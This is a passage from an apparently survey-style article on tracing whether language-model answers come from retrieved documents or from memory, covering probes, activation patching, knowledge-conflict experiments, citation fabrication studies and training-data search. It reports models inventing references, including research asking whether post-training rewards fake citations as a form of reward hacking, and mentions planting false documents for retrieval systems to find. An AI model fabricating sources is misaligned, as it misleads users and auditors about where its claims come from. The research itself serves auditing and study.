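3. If the model knows the name, delete every mention of it, so that the model has to recall it. If the model doesn't know it, leave it in, so that the model has to read it. In that case, delete some other name, so that signs of editing don't give the label away.
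4. Add an unfinished sentence such as "The author of the novel *Frankenstein* is named", let the model complete it, and save the hidden states.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 labelled examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Boer and colleagues report macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two classes. A probe on the last layer alone scored about 0.84 at the first word of the answer. A probe that learned a weighted average of all the layers scored 0.91 to 0.92, relying mostly on the middle ones. A slightly larger classifier applied to the last token of the name scored highest, at 0.96.

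The probe was also 92% to 99% accurate on two question sets that weren't used in training, SQuAD and WebQuestions, but a classifier that only detected whether a question came with a passage would have scored 100% on both. Every SQuAD question came with a passage containing the answer, and the researchers removed the questions that the model could answer unaided. WebQuestions had no passages.

Boer and colleagues ran further tests to check this. When they paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as recalled, so it isn't just detecting that a passage is present. When the unrelated passages happened to contain the right answer, accuracy fell to 0.724 for the linear probe and 0.541 for the larger classifier. So the probes seem to depend partly on whether the words of the answer appear in the context, which they nearly always do when a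 search has worked.

The most relevant cases for an auditor are those where the fact is both stored in the model and stated on the page. AttriWiki excludes these cases from training because nobody can label the origin of the answers. When tested on them, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. Boer and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe detects more than stored knowledge. That seems right, but there is no way to check whether the individual classifications are correct, or whether each answer has a single origin.

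Prompts that contradict the model's memory do provide labels when both sources are present. On these prompts, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probe from Tighidet and colleagues, which was trained on such prompts. AttriWiki's scores here are probably a fairer guide to live use than 0.96. Results also varied a lot between types of fact, and the method works less well on answers that don't centre on a name. Every model needs its own probe, and retraining the model often means making a new one.

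### How a model decides to cite

A probe can find a pattern that accompanies recall even if the model doesn't use it. Similarly, experiments can push a model towards its context or its memory by changing its internal activity, but *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that they don't show whether the unedited model chooses between the two in the same way.

Activation patching, the method van Dort and Heuss used, avoids part of this problem because the values it copies between runs come from the model itself. For each copied value, they calculated

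score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how much more likely the model is to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence in the patched run, an unpatched run with a relevant document, or an unpatched run with an irrelevant one. A score of 1 means that the copied value fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it had no effect.

No single component controlled citing. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

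They then made the components that favour citation 20% stronger. On simple questions, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed. This is some of the best evidence that citing can run in parallel with answering, since someone could make a model cite more without making it rely more on its documents. The two may not be completely separate, however, because the same change raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64% on harder questions with several documents.

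Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, tried to turn internal activity into a detector for bad citations. They treat each layer's attention update as reading and its feed-forward update as recall. At the token that names the source, they calculate four scores:

- **Contextual alignment:** the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the citation and an average of the hidden states of the source documents, weighted by attention.
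- **Attention to the first token:** the share of attention that goes to the start of the input, which they think helps the model combine information.
- **Parametric force:** the length of the feed-forward update, ‖v_ffn‖.
- **Pathway alignment:** the cosine similarity between the attention update and the feed-forward update.

The tests used two Llama models and long reports written from up to 15 documents. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.737. It caught 69% of the bad citations, and 33% of its flags were right. Flagging at random would have been right about 19% of the time, the share of that model's citations that were bad.

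Good citations had more parametric force than bad ones, which is surprising if one thinks memory causes citation errors. But "good" here means that another language model judged the claim to be supported by the cited document. The labels therefore don't show whether the claim came from the document, and a post-rationalised citation counts as good.

Post-rationalisation could explain the result, since a model that already knows a fact would show strong recall. Dassen and colleagues reply that good citations also require attention to the documents. Their evidence is clear in the smaller model but mixed in the larger one, where contextual alignment was higher for good citations with one classifier, lower with another and no different with the third. The length of the feed-forward update is also a crude measure of recall, because those layers do more than recall facts.

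### Detecting whether a page was in the training data

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Computational Reality Monitoring. The experiments measure something other than models' reliance on memory, although the paper's subtitle says the method detects it.

They run a model with and without a document in its context, and take the hidden state at the last token in each layer. The score for layer ℓ is

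shift_ℓ = (h_ℓ with document − h_ℓ without document) · v_ℓ

where v_ℓ is the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier then combines the scores from several layers.

The labels record whether each document was probably in the model's training data. The main test used 250 short Wikipedia passages. Half came from before March 2017, so the models had almost certainly trained on them, and half came from after February 2018. Across nine models, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95.

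Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show where an answer came from. A model can read the year 1889 from a Wikipedia article in its context that was also in its training data. Or it can recall 1889 from thousands of pages in its training data, even when its context contains a travel blog published last week that gives the date. Yu and colleagues state plainly that their method doesn't certify which source any individual answer used.

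The method may not detect training data at all. On another benchmark, MIMIR, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how MIMIR divides its documents. But the two halves of their own main test differ in date, so the classifier may have learned to tell older articles from newer ones. Matching the passages by topic made little difference, but that doesn't rule this out, because articles on the same topic can still differ in age.

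### Why most flags would be wrong

A detector can rank claims fairly well and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags, because memory claims are uncommon. Suppose that 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B in the main substitution experiment. Suppose also that the detector catches 68% of the memory claims and wrongly flags 25% of the others. These two rates are roughly what an AUROC of 0.79 would imply.

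| | From memory | From the passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 230 | 286 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 688 | 714 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 286 flags are right, about one in five. In general, if π is the share of claims from memory, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

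With the same detector, the share falls to 12% if 4.6% of claims come from memory, which is the rate Abbas and colleagues found with the smallest edits. It rises to 34% if 15.7% of claims come from memory, which is the rate for Llama-3.1-8B.

Whether to show users such flags depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed memory claim cost c. A correct flag then saves c and a wrong one loses 1, so flagging pays only if

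share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are right. Abbas and colleagues got no more than 45% right on any of their six models, so under that assumption, adding flags always made the system report its sources less accurately.

Missing a memory claim is arguably worse than raising a false flag, which only sends the reader to check a sound citation. In the example, flagging is worthwhile if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false flag. Even when a miss counted as five times as bad, the largest reduction in total harm that Abbas and colleagues found was 46%, on Qwen2.5-14B, and it required flagging 35% of the claims. Readers who see that many warnings, most of them wrong, may well start to ignore them.

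The scores could still help an auditor decide which claims to test properly. In the example, running value substitution on the 286 flagged claims would cover 56 of the 82 memory claims, while testing 286 claims at random would cover about 23.

### Who can run these methods

| Method | Access needed | Work per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Context contrast | Token probabilities for a given text, with and without the passages | 2 forward passes |
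| Leave-one-out | The same | 1 pass per passage, plus 1 |
| ContextCite | The same | 32 to 256 passes |
| Linear probe | Hidden states from when the model answered | Very little, after training a probe for that model |
| FACTUM | Hidden states and attention weights | Little, after training a classifier |
| Computational Reality Monitoring | Hidden states, with and without the document | 2 runs |
| Activation patching | Ability to overwrite internal values | Many runs, so suited only to research |
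| Value substitution | Ability to supply the passages | 1 new answer |

Anyone with suitable hardware can use all of these methods on an open-weight model. A hospital or law firm that runs such a model on its own documents could therefore score every answer. Context contrast would add little computation, since Abbas and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly a hundredth of the computation needed to generate a new answer.

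Outsiders can't see the hidden states of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, or the token probabilities that context contrast needs. So only the developer, or an auditor it gives special access, can run most of these methods. Running them on a similar open-weight model wouldn't help much, because that model has different memories and would need its own probe.

Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can't compare runs with and without the passages unless someone saved a copy of them.

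Someone with ordinary API access can imitate context contrast by turning search off, asking the question 20 times, and counting how often the answer is 1889. This shows whether the model can produce the date unaided, which is weak evidence of where the original answer came from. Without passages, the six models in the study by Abbas and colleagues could produce the value for 33% to 84% of the claims that came from memory, but also for 10% to 60% of those that came from the passages.

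## When the model's memory and the retrieved text disagree

Value substitution deliberately makes a page disagree with the model's memory, but disagreements can also arise in ordinary use. Facts change after a model's training ends, web pages go out of date, and some pages were wrong from the start. When the page and the model's memory disagree, an auditor wants to know which one the answer relied on and whether it mentioned the other.

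### Three kinds of conflict

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, use the field's usual division of knowledge conflicts into three kinds:

- Context against memory: the retrieved page dates the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1893, and the weights hold 1889.
- Passage against passage: one retrieved page gives 1889 and another gives 1893.
- Memory against itself: with no page in view, the model answers 1889 to one wording of the question and 1887 to another.

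Augenstein traces conflicts within a model's memory to contradictory training text about the same fact, and measures them with semantic entropy. One way to calculate this is to ask the model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and take the entropy of the groups' shares. If 18 of 20 answers give 1889 and two give 1887, the entropy is 0.33. An even split gives 0.69. *KScope* (2025) found consistent answers more often than conflicting ones, and when a model's answers conflicted, the right one was usually among them. Consistent answers may still be wrong.

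A single search can produce more than one kind of conflict. If two retrieved pages disagree and one matches the model's memory, the pages conflict with each other, and the second page also conflicts with the model's memory.

### Two findings that seem to contradict each other

The early evidence suggested that models cling to their memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers, and replaced the answer throughout the supporting passage with another of the same type. In one example, the altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". Among questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage, they calculated

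memorisation ratio = (original answers) / (original answers + substituted answers)

The researchers' main models were versions of T5, a text generator, that they had trained to answer questions from passages. The version trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on NewsQA did so up to 75% of the time.

The models gave the memorised answer instead of the one in the retrieved text most often on questions like those they were trained on. The Natural Questions model had a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers.

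Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite in eight chatbot-era models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without documents, and have it write a background passage supporting its answer.
2. Have ChatGPT write a fluent passage from scratch in support of a different answer.
3. Check that each passage supports its answer, and that the model repeats its own answer when given its own passage. (This removes answers the model doesn't hold firmly, which were 2% to 17% of those on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.)
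4. Ask again with the opposing passage in view. The model chooses between its original answer, the opposing one and "uncertain".

On PopQA, with two opposing passages and none in support, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, and none of the eight models exceeded 15.8%. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the ratio ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for the small model Vicuna-7B, so compliance with the passages varied by model and type of question.

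### The three-regime explanation

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the results only look contradictory because researchers have been comparing different situations:

- The model sees one document and nothing else. The coherence of the document then matters most.
- The model's own answer is also in play, for example because it has already given it. How well the model knows the fact then matters most.
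- The instructions specify which source to use, and this overrides everything else.

Jeripity Venkata reports that Longpre and colleagues found 47% of answers came from memory "across seven models", and that Xie and colleagues found 96% came from the document. The 47% doesn't seem to come from Longpre and colleagues' paper. The 96% matches a result for ChatGPT on PopQA, but the model was given two opposing passages instead of one. Jeripity Venkata subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 49 points, although the first counts answers that stayed with memory and the second counts answers that followed the document. The reference list also credits Longpre and colleagues' paper to three people who didn't write it.

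The new experiments are more useful. They paired each of 450 PopQA questions with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". The table shows how often each model repeated the false answer.

| Model | Document alone | After the model had answered: obscure facts | After the model had answered: famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
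|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The last column, based on 100 of the questions, shows the strongest result. When given the same document and told to use only that document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

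The two middle columns support the claim about familiar facts for every model except Gemini. They don't show why the models resisted the document. In this condition, the model first gave its own answer, and the next message told it that a new source disagreed. Either its earlier answer or that warning could have made it less likely to follow the document. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when the prompt reminded it of its answer but left out the warning.

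These experiments don't test coherence, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. In the first column, a sentence with no argument or detail was enough to override the answers Claude and GPT-5.5 remembered almost every time, which counts slightly against the theory.

The best evidence on coherence comes from Xie and colleagues, who found that the same models resisted passages with swapped names but accepted fluent ones. One swapped passage called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, so the rest of the sentence still pointed to the old answer. Perhaps a document doesn't have to be persuasive as long as nothing in it reveals the change.

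Fouilhé and colleagues found further support in tests of 31 open-weight models. Replacing a one-line false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But the passage's length may account for some of this increase. When they put an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the one-line claim and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the claim 93% of the time, up from 29%. In several other model families, the same paragraph often made models less likely to follow the claim.

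Coherence therefore probably explains much of the disagreement between the two original papers, but so does the choice of models. Longpre and colleagues tested small models on questions the models had often seen in training, while Xie and colleagues tested general-purpose chatbots.

### What moves the balance

Many models rely more on memory for facts that appeared often in training. Researchers usually can't count those appearances directly, so they estimate them from Wikipedia page views or from how often a name occurs in ordinary text. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it, it kept that answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested, did not. It was reportedly trained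 on 36 trillion tokens, so it may have learned even obscure capitals well. The frequency measure could also be a poor match for its training data.

Augenstein reports that models were harder to correct on facts that change regularly than on facts that never change. Whether a fact changes over time predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. This is unfortunate, since changing facts are the ones a model most needs to look up.

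A model is more likely to fall back on memory when the substituted answer is implausible, as Abbas and colleagues found when they moved dates by centuries instead of years. In Longpre and colleagues' test, when a passage contained a name where a date or number belonged, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Models are also more likely to follow a detailed passage. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one full passage supporting its remembered answer and another opposing it, it chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when they cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer. Cutting the supporting passage the same way made almost no difference.

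The number of passages on each side has a large effect. These are the memorisation ratios on PopQA:

| Passages supporting the model's answer | Passages opposing it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4, which kept its answer half the time even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. It fits ChatGPT less well, since ChatGPT chose the opposing answer more often than its own when given one passage for each.

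A model sometimes answers from memory even when all the retrieved passages agree on a different answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested older models that read many passages at once, and found that 2% to 15% of their answers still came from memory after every passage had been changed.

The order of the passages can matter more than their content. Llama2-7B kept its own answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when that passage came last. GPT-4's rate barely changed. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when memory and context disagreed, models relied more on memory as the context grew.

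When a model remembers a wrong answer and the retrieved document contains the right one, the model is more likely to keep its mistake if the wrong answer also appears somewhere in the document. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports this effect and found that adding worked examples to the prompt didn't remove it. A page that corrects a common error will often have to state the error, so the effect could be quite common in practice.

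The wording of the question can matter more than most of these factors. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a question-and-answer format with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of", the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory changed by 95 percentage points. A rate measured with only one prompt therefore doesn't describe a model well.

### How training shapes the choice

*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) uses synthetic training text to study how models learn to balance memory with information in their context. Models learned a robust balance only when the training text had all three of these properties: documents repeated their own facts, documents contained a moderate amount of internal inconsistency, and some facts were much more common than others.

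People who prepare training data usually regard all three as defects. A plausible explanation for why they help is that repetition trains a model to copy from earlier in the text, inconsistency trains it not to copy blindly, and a skewed distribution leaves it with some facts memorized well and others it must get from the text. If so, a developer who cleans the data too thoroughly might make a model worse at using documents.

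Post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) can increase or decrease a model's use of memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3's use of memory by 12.7 percentage points, averaged over six types of fact. In the Ministral-3 family, the standard assistant versions used memory 20.9 points more than the raw models, and the versions trained to reason used it 5.0 points less.

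A developer can also directly train a model to follow the retrieved text. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training set, and the memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, apparently because the model had learned to use the passage instead of guessing from memory.

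### When the user takes a side

The user may also have an opinion. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. Before each question, the prompt could contain a claim from a user, a claim from a document, or both, and each claim could be right or wrong.

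They estimated the influence of each source with a logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β_P·P + δ_U·U + β_U·U·R_U + δ_D·D + β_D·D·R_D

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and P is 1 if the model answers correctly unaided. U is 1 if the user makes a claim, and D is 1 if the document does. R_U and R_D are 1 if the corresponding claim is correct. A correct claim in the document multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(δ_D + β_D), and a correct claim from the user multiplies them by e^(δ_U + β_U).

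For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct document multiplied the odds by about 10.5 and a correct user by 7.9. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training seems to strengthen the preference for documents, since the Llama models favoured users before it and documents after it.

The figures for users and documents can be compared with each other, but not with the figure for memory. The first two compare a correct claim with no claim, while the memory figure compares a model that knows the answer with one that gets it wrong. So although already knowing the answer multiplied GPT-4o's odds by 70, this doesn't show that memory dominates.

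Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it usually accepts correct claims when its own answer is wrong, but also usually abandons a correct answer when it meets a false claim. Between 66.7% and 96.3% of the models fell into this group, depending on the questions and on who made the claim. In one comparison, models kept a correct answer 31% of the time when a document contradicted it and 41% of the time when a user did.

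These were short template sentences, and the "document" was little more than a label. Still, an auditor who reruns a question should include the user's earlier messages, because if the user has insisted on 1893, a model may give that year even though neither its memory nor any retrieved page contains it.

### How often real pages cause conflicts

Most of these experiments use conflicts that researchers made up. Augenstein and colleagues built DRUID, a dataset of real claims and real retrieved evidence, and found that knowledge conflicts were rare in it. Models also resisted real documents less than artificial ones. They made more use of documents that closely resembled the question and of those with direct, assertive language, such as fact-checking articles.

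The rates in the tables above therefore apply only to conflicts, and are little help in estimating how often an ordinary answer involves one. Conflicts matter to an auditor even when they are rare, because they include most cases where a search was supposed to correct an outdated memory.

### Three policies and what each leaves behind

The developer of a search product can leave the choice between memory and retrieved text to the model, or can set a policy. For example, a retrieved page might date the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1893 when the model would otherwise answer 1889 with a probability of 0.90.

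| Policy | Answer | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the source | "It opened in 1893", with a link | The page contains the claim and probably produced it. The model's disagreement leaves no record |
| Trust memory when confident | "It opened in 1889" | The page in the log contradicts the answer, so the page didn't supply the year. Only a logged confidence score would explain why the system ignored it |
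| Report the disagreement | "The page gives 1893, but other information suggests 1889" | The answer contains both years. The auditor can read the page, but can test the other year only by rerunning the question without it |

Following the source is the easiest policy to audit, because anyone with a saved copy of the page can see where the answer came from. All five models in Jeripity Venkata's test followed the document when told to use only that. But a system that follows the page also repeats its mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with the old PayPal article. People can also plant false documents where a retrieval system will find them.

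This policy also suits some tasks better than others. *Task Matters* (2026) found that asking a model to explain its answer, or repeating the passage, made it rely more on the passage. This helped on tasks that needed only the passage and hurt on tasks that needed the model's own knowledge. The same tendencies biased models that judged other models' answers, which is a concern for anyone who uses a model to check citations.

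A system can rely on the model's memory only when the model is confident. If m is the answer from memory and s is the answer from the source, the system gives m when p(m | question) is above a threshold τ, and s otherwise. With τ at 0.80, it would answer 1889 from memory when asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened. It would use the retrieved page for the opening year of a village museum if the model gave no year a probability above 0.01 from memory.

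*Parameters vs. Context* (Bi et al., 2026) introduces a control of roughly this kind, called CK-PLUG. On Llama-3-8B, adjusting it varied the share of answers that matched memory from 9.9% to 71.9%. The share was 42.1% without the control. CK-PLUG can also adjust itself according to the model's confidence in each source.

The rule works only if the confidence score is reliable. When Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4 without documents, it answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions incorrectly and declined only 0.5%, so its willingness to answer was a poor sign that it was right. Some evidence suggests that models are more likely to keep their own answers when those answers are correct. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false document 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time when it had been right. The other four models showed no statistically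 significant difference.

A model can also be confident about something that is no longer true. In 2022 a new antenna raised the Eiffel Tower's height from 324 to 330 metres. A model that learned the old figure from thousands of pages could easily repeat it even when a retrieved page gives the new one. In this case, following the source would have been right. The auditor would find the correct page in the log and a wrong answer that might cite it.

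When the model reports the disagreement instead of silently choosing between its memory and the retrieved text, the reader learns that there is a problem and the auditor has a record of it in the answer. But the answer is longer and less decisive, and a model that reports disagreements too often would send readers to check pages that are accurate.

### Models that object to a source

Some models report disagreements without being told to. In the substitution experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B sometimes gave the false date from the passages along with the date from its memory, and added that the source looked wrong. When the altered passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed "unusually high".

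Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as an objection only if it contained both values and questioned the source.

| Model | Answers with an objection | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B and 3B | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 140 | 25.7% |

The jump between 7 and 14 billion parameters is large, but the researchers wrote their list of objecting phrases after reading the largest model's answers, so they could have missed objections worded differently. A cruder count suggests that the difference is real. Among answers the test couldn't classify, 58% of Qwen2.5-14B's contained both values, compared with 16% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

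About four fifths of the larger model's objections concerned an ordinary year that contradicted what it had learned, rather than an impossible date. It objected more often to bigger changes, with 43 objections when the date moved by two to five years, 140 at the standard distance and 193 when it moved by more than a century. The model therefore usually didn't object to small errors, which readers are also least likely to notice.

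An answer that follows a retrieved passage while objecting to it is hard to attribute to one source. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages, but human annotators often disagreed. The annotators' majority view differed from the automatic label in 20 cases. In 18 of these, the majority attributed the answer to memory, and 15 of those 18 answers had followed the passage while objecting to it. Leaving out the answers with objections would raise Qwen2.5-14B's share of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. An auditor would do better to record such an answer as "both, with an objection" than to assign it to a single source.

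Developers can also try to detect conflicts with a separate component. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built TCR, a system that gives the model three scores before it answers: how closely the passage matches the question in meaning, how consistent the two are in their facts, and how likely the model is to know the answer unaided. On a test set of 5,000 facts, TCR detected conflicts with an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.779 for a prompt alone. With TCR, the rate at which misleading passages overrode the model also fell by 29.3 percentage points.

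The detection score may not detect conflicts between a retrieved passage and the model's memory. Ye and colleagues trained the detector on pairs of statements that contradict each other, but the consistency score compares the passage with the question. For example, the question "What year did the Eiffel Tower open?" contains no date for a passage to contradict, and the comparison leaves out the model's own answer.

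The scores would still be worth logging because they record what the system detected before it produced an answer. But TCR passes them only to the model, so the reader may still see 1893 with no sign of the disagreement.

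## Tracing an answer that involved no lookup

If the search trace is empty and no document reached the context by another route, the answer came from the model's weights. The auditor may still want to know which training documents put it there. The model's probabilities and internal activity can't identify those documents, because at best they indicate that the answer came from memory. The auditor can instead ask the model, search its training data for matching text, or estimate which documents influenced the answer. The work required increases steeply in that order, from a single question to thousands of hours of computing.

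### Asking the model for its source

Most people start by asking the model where it got the fact. It will usually name a book, a paper or a website, but it generates that reference as it generated the answer, by producing probable tokens. The weights don't record which documents a fact came from, so the model can't look up the source. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model invents a reference by combining names, title words and venues that go together in a field, such as the author "Vaswani" and the conference "NeurIPS" in machine learning. References follow a strict format, so a made-up one looks just like a real one.

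In one study, researchers asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, then searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Of about 332,000 references, 50.3% matched no real work. The rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek's model, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The models did better on famous papers, presumably because their training text repeated the full reference many times. They did worst on recent ones, inventing 98.8% of the references dated 2025, when most of the models came out, compared with 27.6% of those dated 2000.

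These figures combine runs with and without online search. Search made no consistent difference, which is surprising because search products now rarely cite web addresses that don't exist. Perhaps the models didn't always search when they could.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without web search. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Across about 24,500 responses, 55.4% named a paper that doesn't seem to exist. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Fifty of the passages had been published with an invented reference, so some may have had no suitable paper to find.

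Many of the references to real papers still contained errors. In this table, a reference counts as real if its title and at least one identifier lead to the same paper.

| Model | Responses naming a real paper | Author list correct, among those | Every field correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

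Typically, the model got the first author right and made up the others. One model gave the exact title of a heart study but the identifier of an orthodontics paper. One would expect errors like these if a model assembles a reference from separate associations.

A few models sometimes decline instead. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses, on the grounds that it couldn't supply reliable details. It had the lowest overall rate of invented references, 10.2%, but when it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented.

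Asking a model for sources can make it fabricate more of them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 900 questions. Some were raw text predictors and others had post-training. Adding a request for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the raw ones. Naboulsi concludes that it is possible but unproven that post-training rewards models for answers that look well sourced. Instruction-following would also explain the result, since a model that follows a request for citations but has no source will write something that looks like one.

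Models trained to search may be especially prone to inventing references when they have no search tools. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 without internet access. In every pair, the newer model invented more references per response, mainly because it cited much more. The suggested explanation is that training with search tools taught the models to cite routinely, and they continue to do so without the tools. This is only a conjecture, but an auditor shouldn't take a confident list of links as a sign that the model searched.

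Asking the model to check its own references doesn't solve the problem either. In *GhostCite*, models judged 50 real and 50 fake references and got an average of 38% right. Random guessing would get about 50%, so something else may have gone wrong in that test, such as answers in a format that the software couldn't read.

If the reference is real, it may support the claim, but the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. The work might not even have been in the training data.

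### Invented cases in court

The best-known examples come from the courts. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions since then have involved people representing themselves.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases has fallen each quarter this year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Even so, this year's 1,390 cases make up about 60% of the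 database. The database can't show how often AI invents material, because it includes only cases where a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

Fewer people check the references in scientific papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that one in 2,828 papers contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

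### Searching the training data for matching text

An auditor who has the training data can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. The system finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

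Reading that much text for every answer would be too slow, so the researchers prepare an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so all the places where the text continues "the Eiffel Tower opened" are in one block. To find the block, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries.

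The same search also handles phrases that aren't in the data. It then ends at the gap where the phrase would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with it. One search from each token of the answer therefore gives the longest match that starts there. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
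2. Keep the most distinctive matches. The system multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a match, which gives a low score to long matches and to ones with rare words. It keeps the lowest-scoring ones, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. For a typical answer of 458 tokens, that is 23 matches.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match, at random if there are more.
4. Merge matches that overlap, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
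5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the whole answer.

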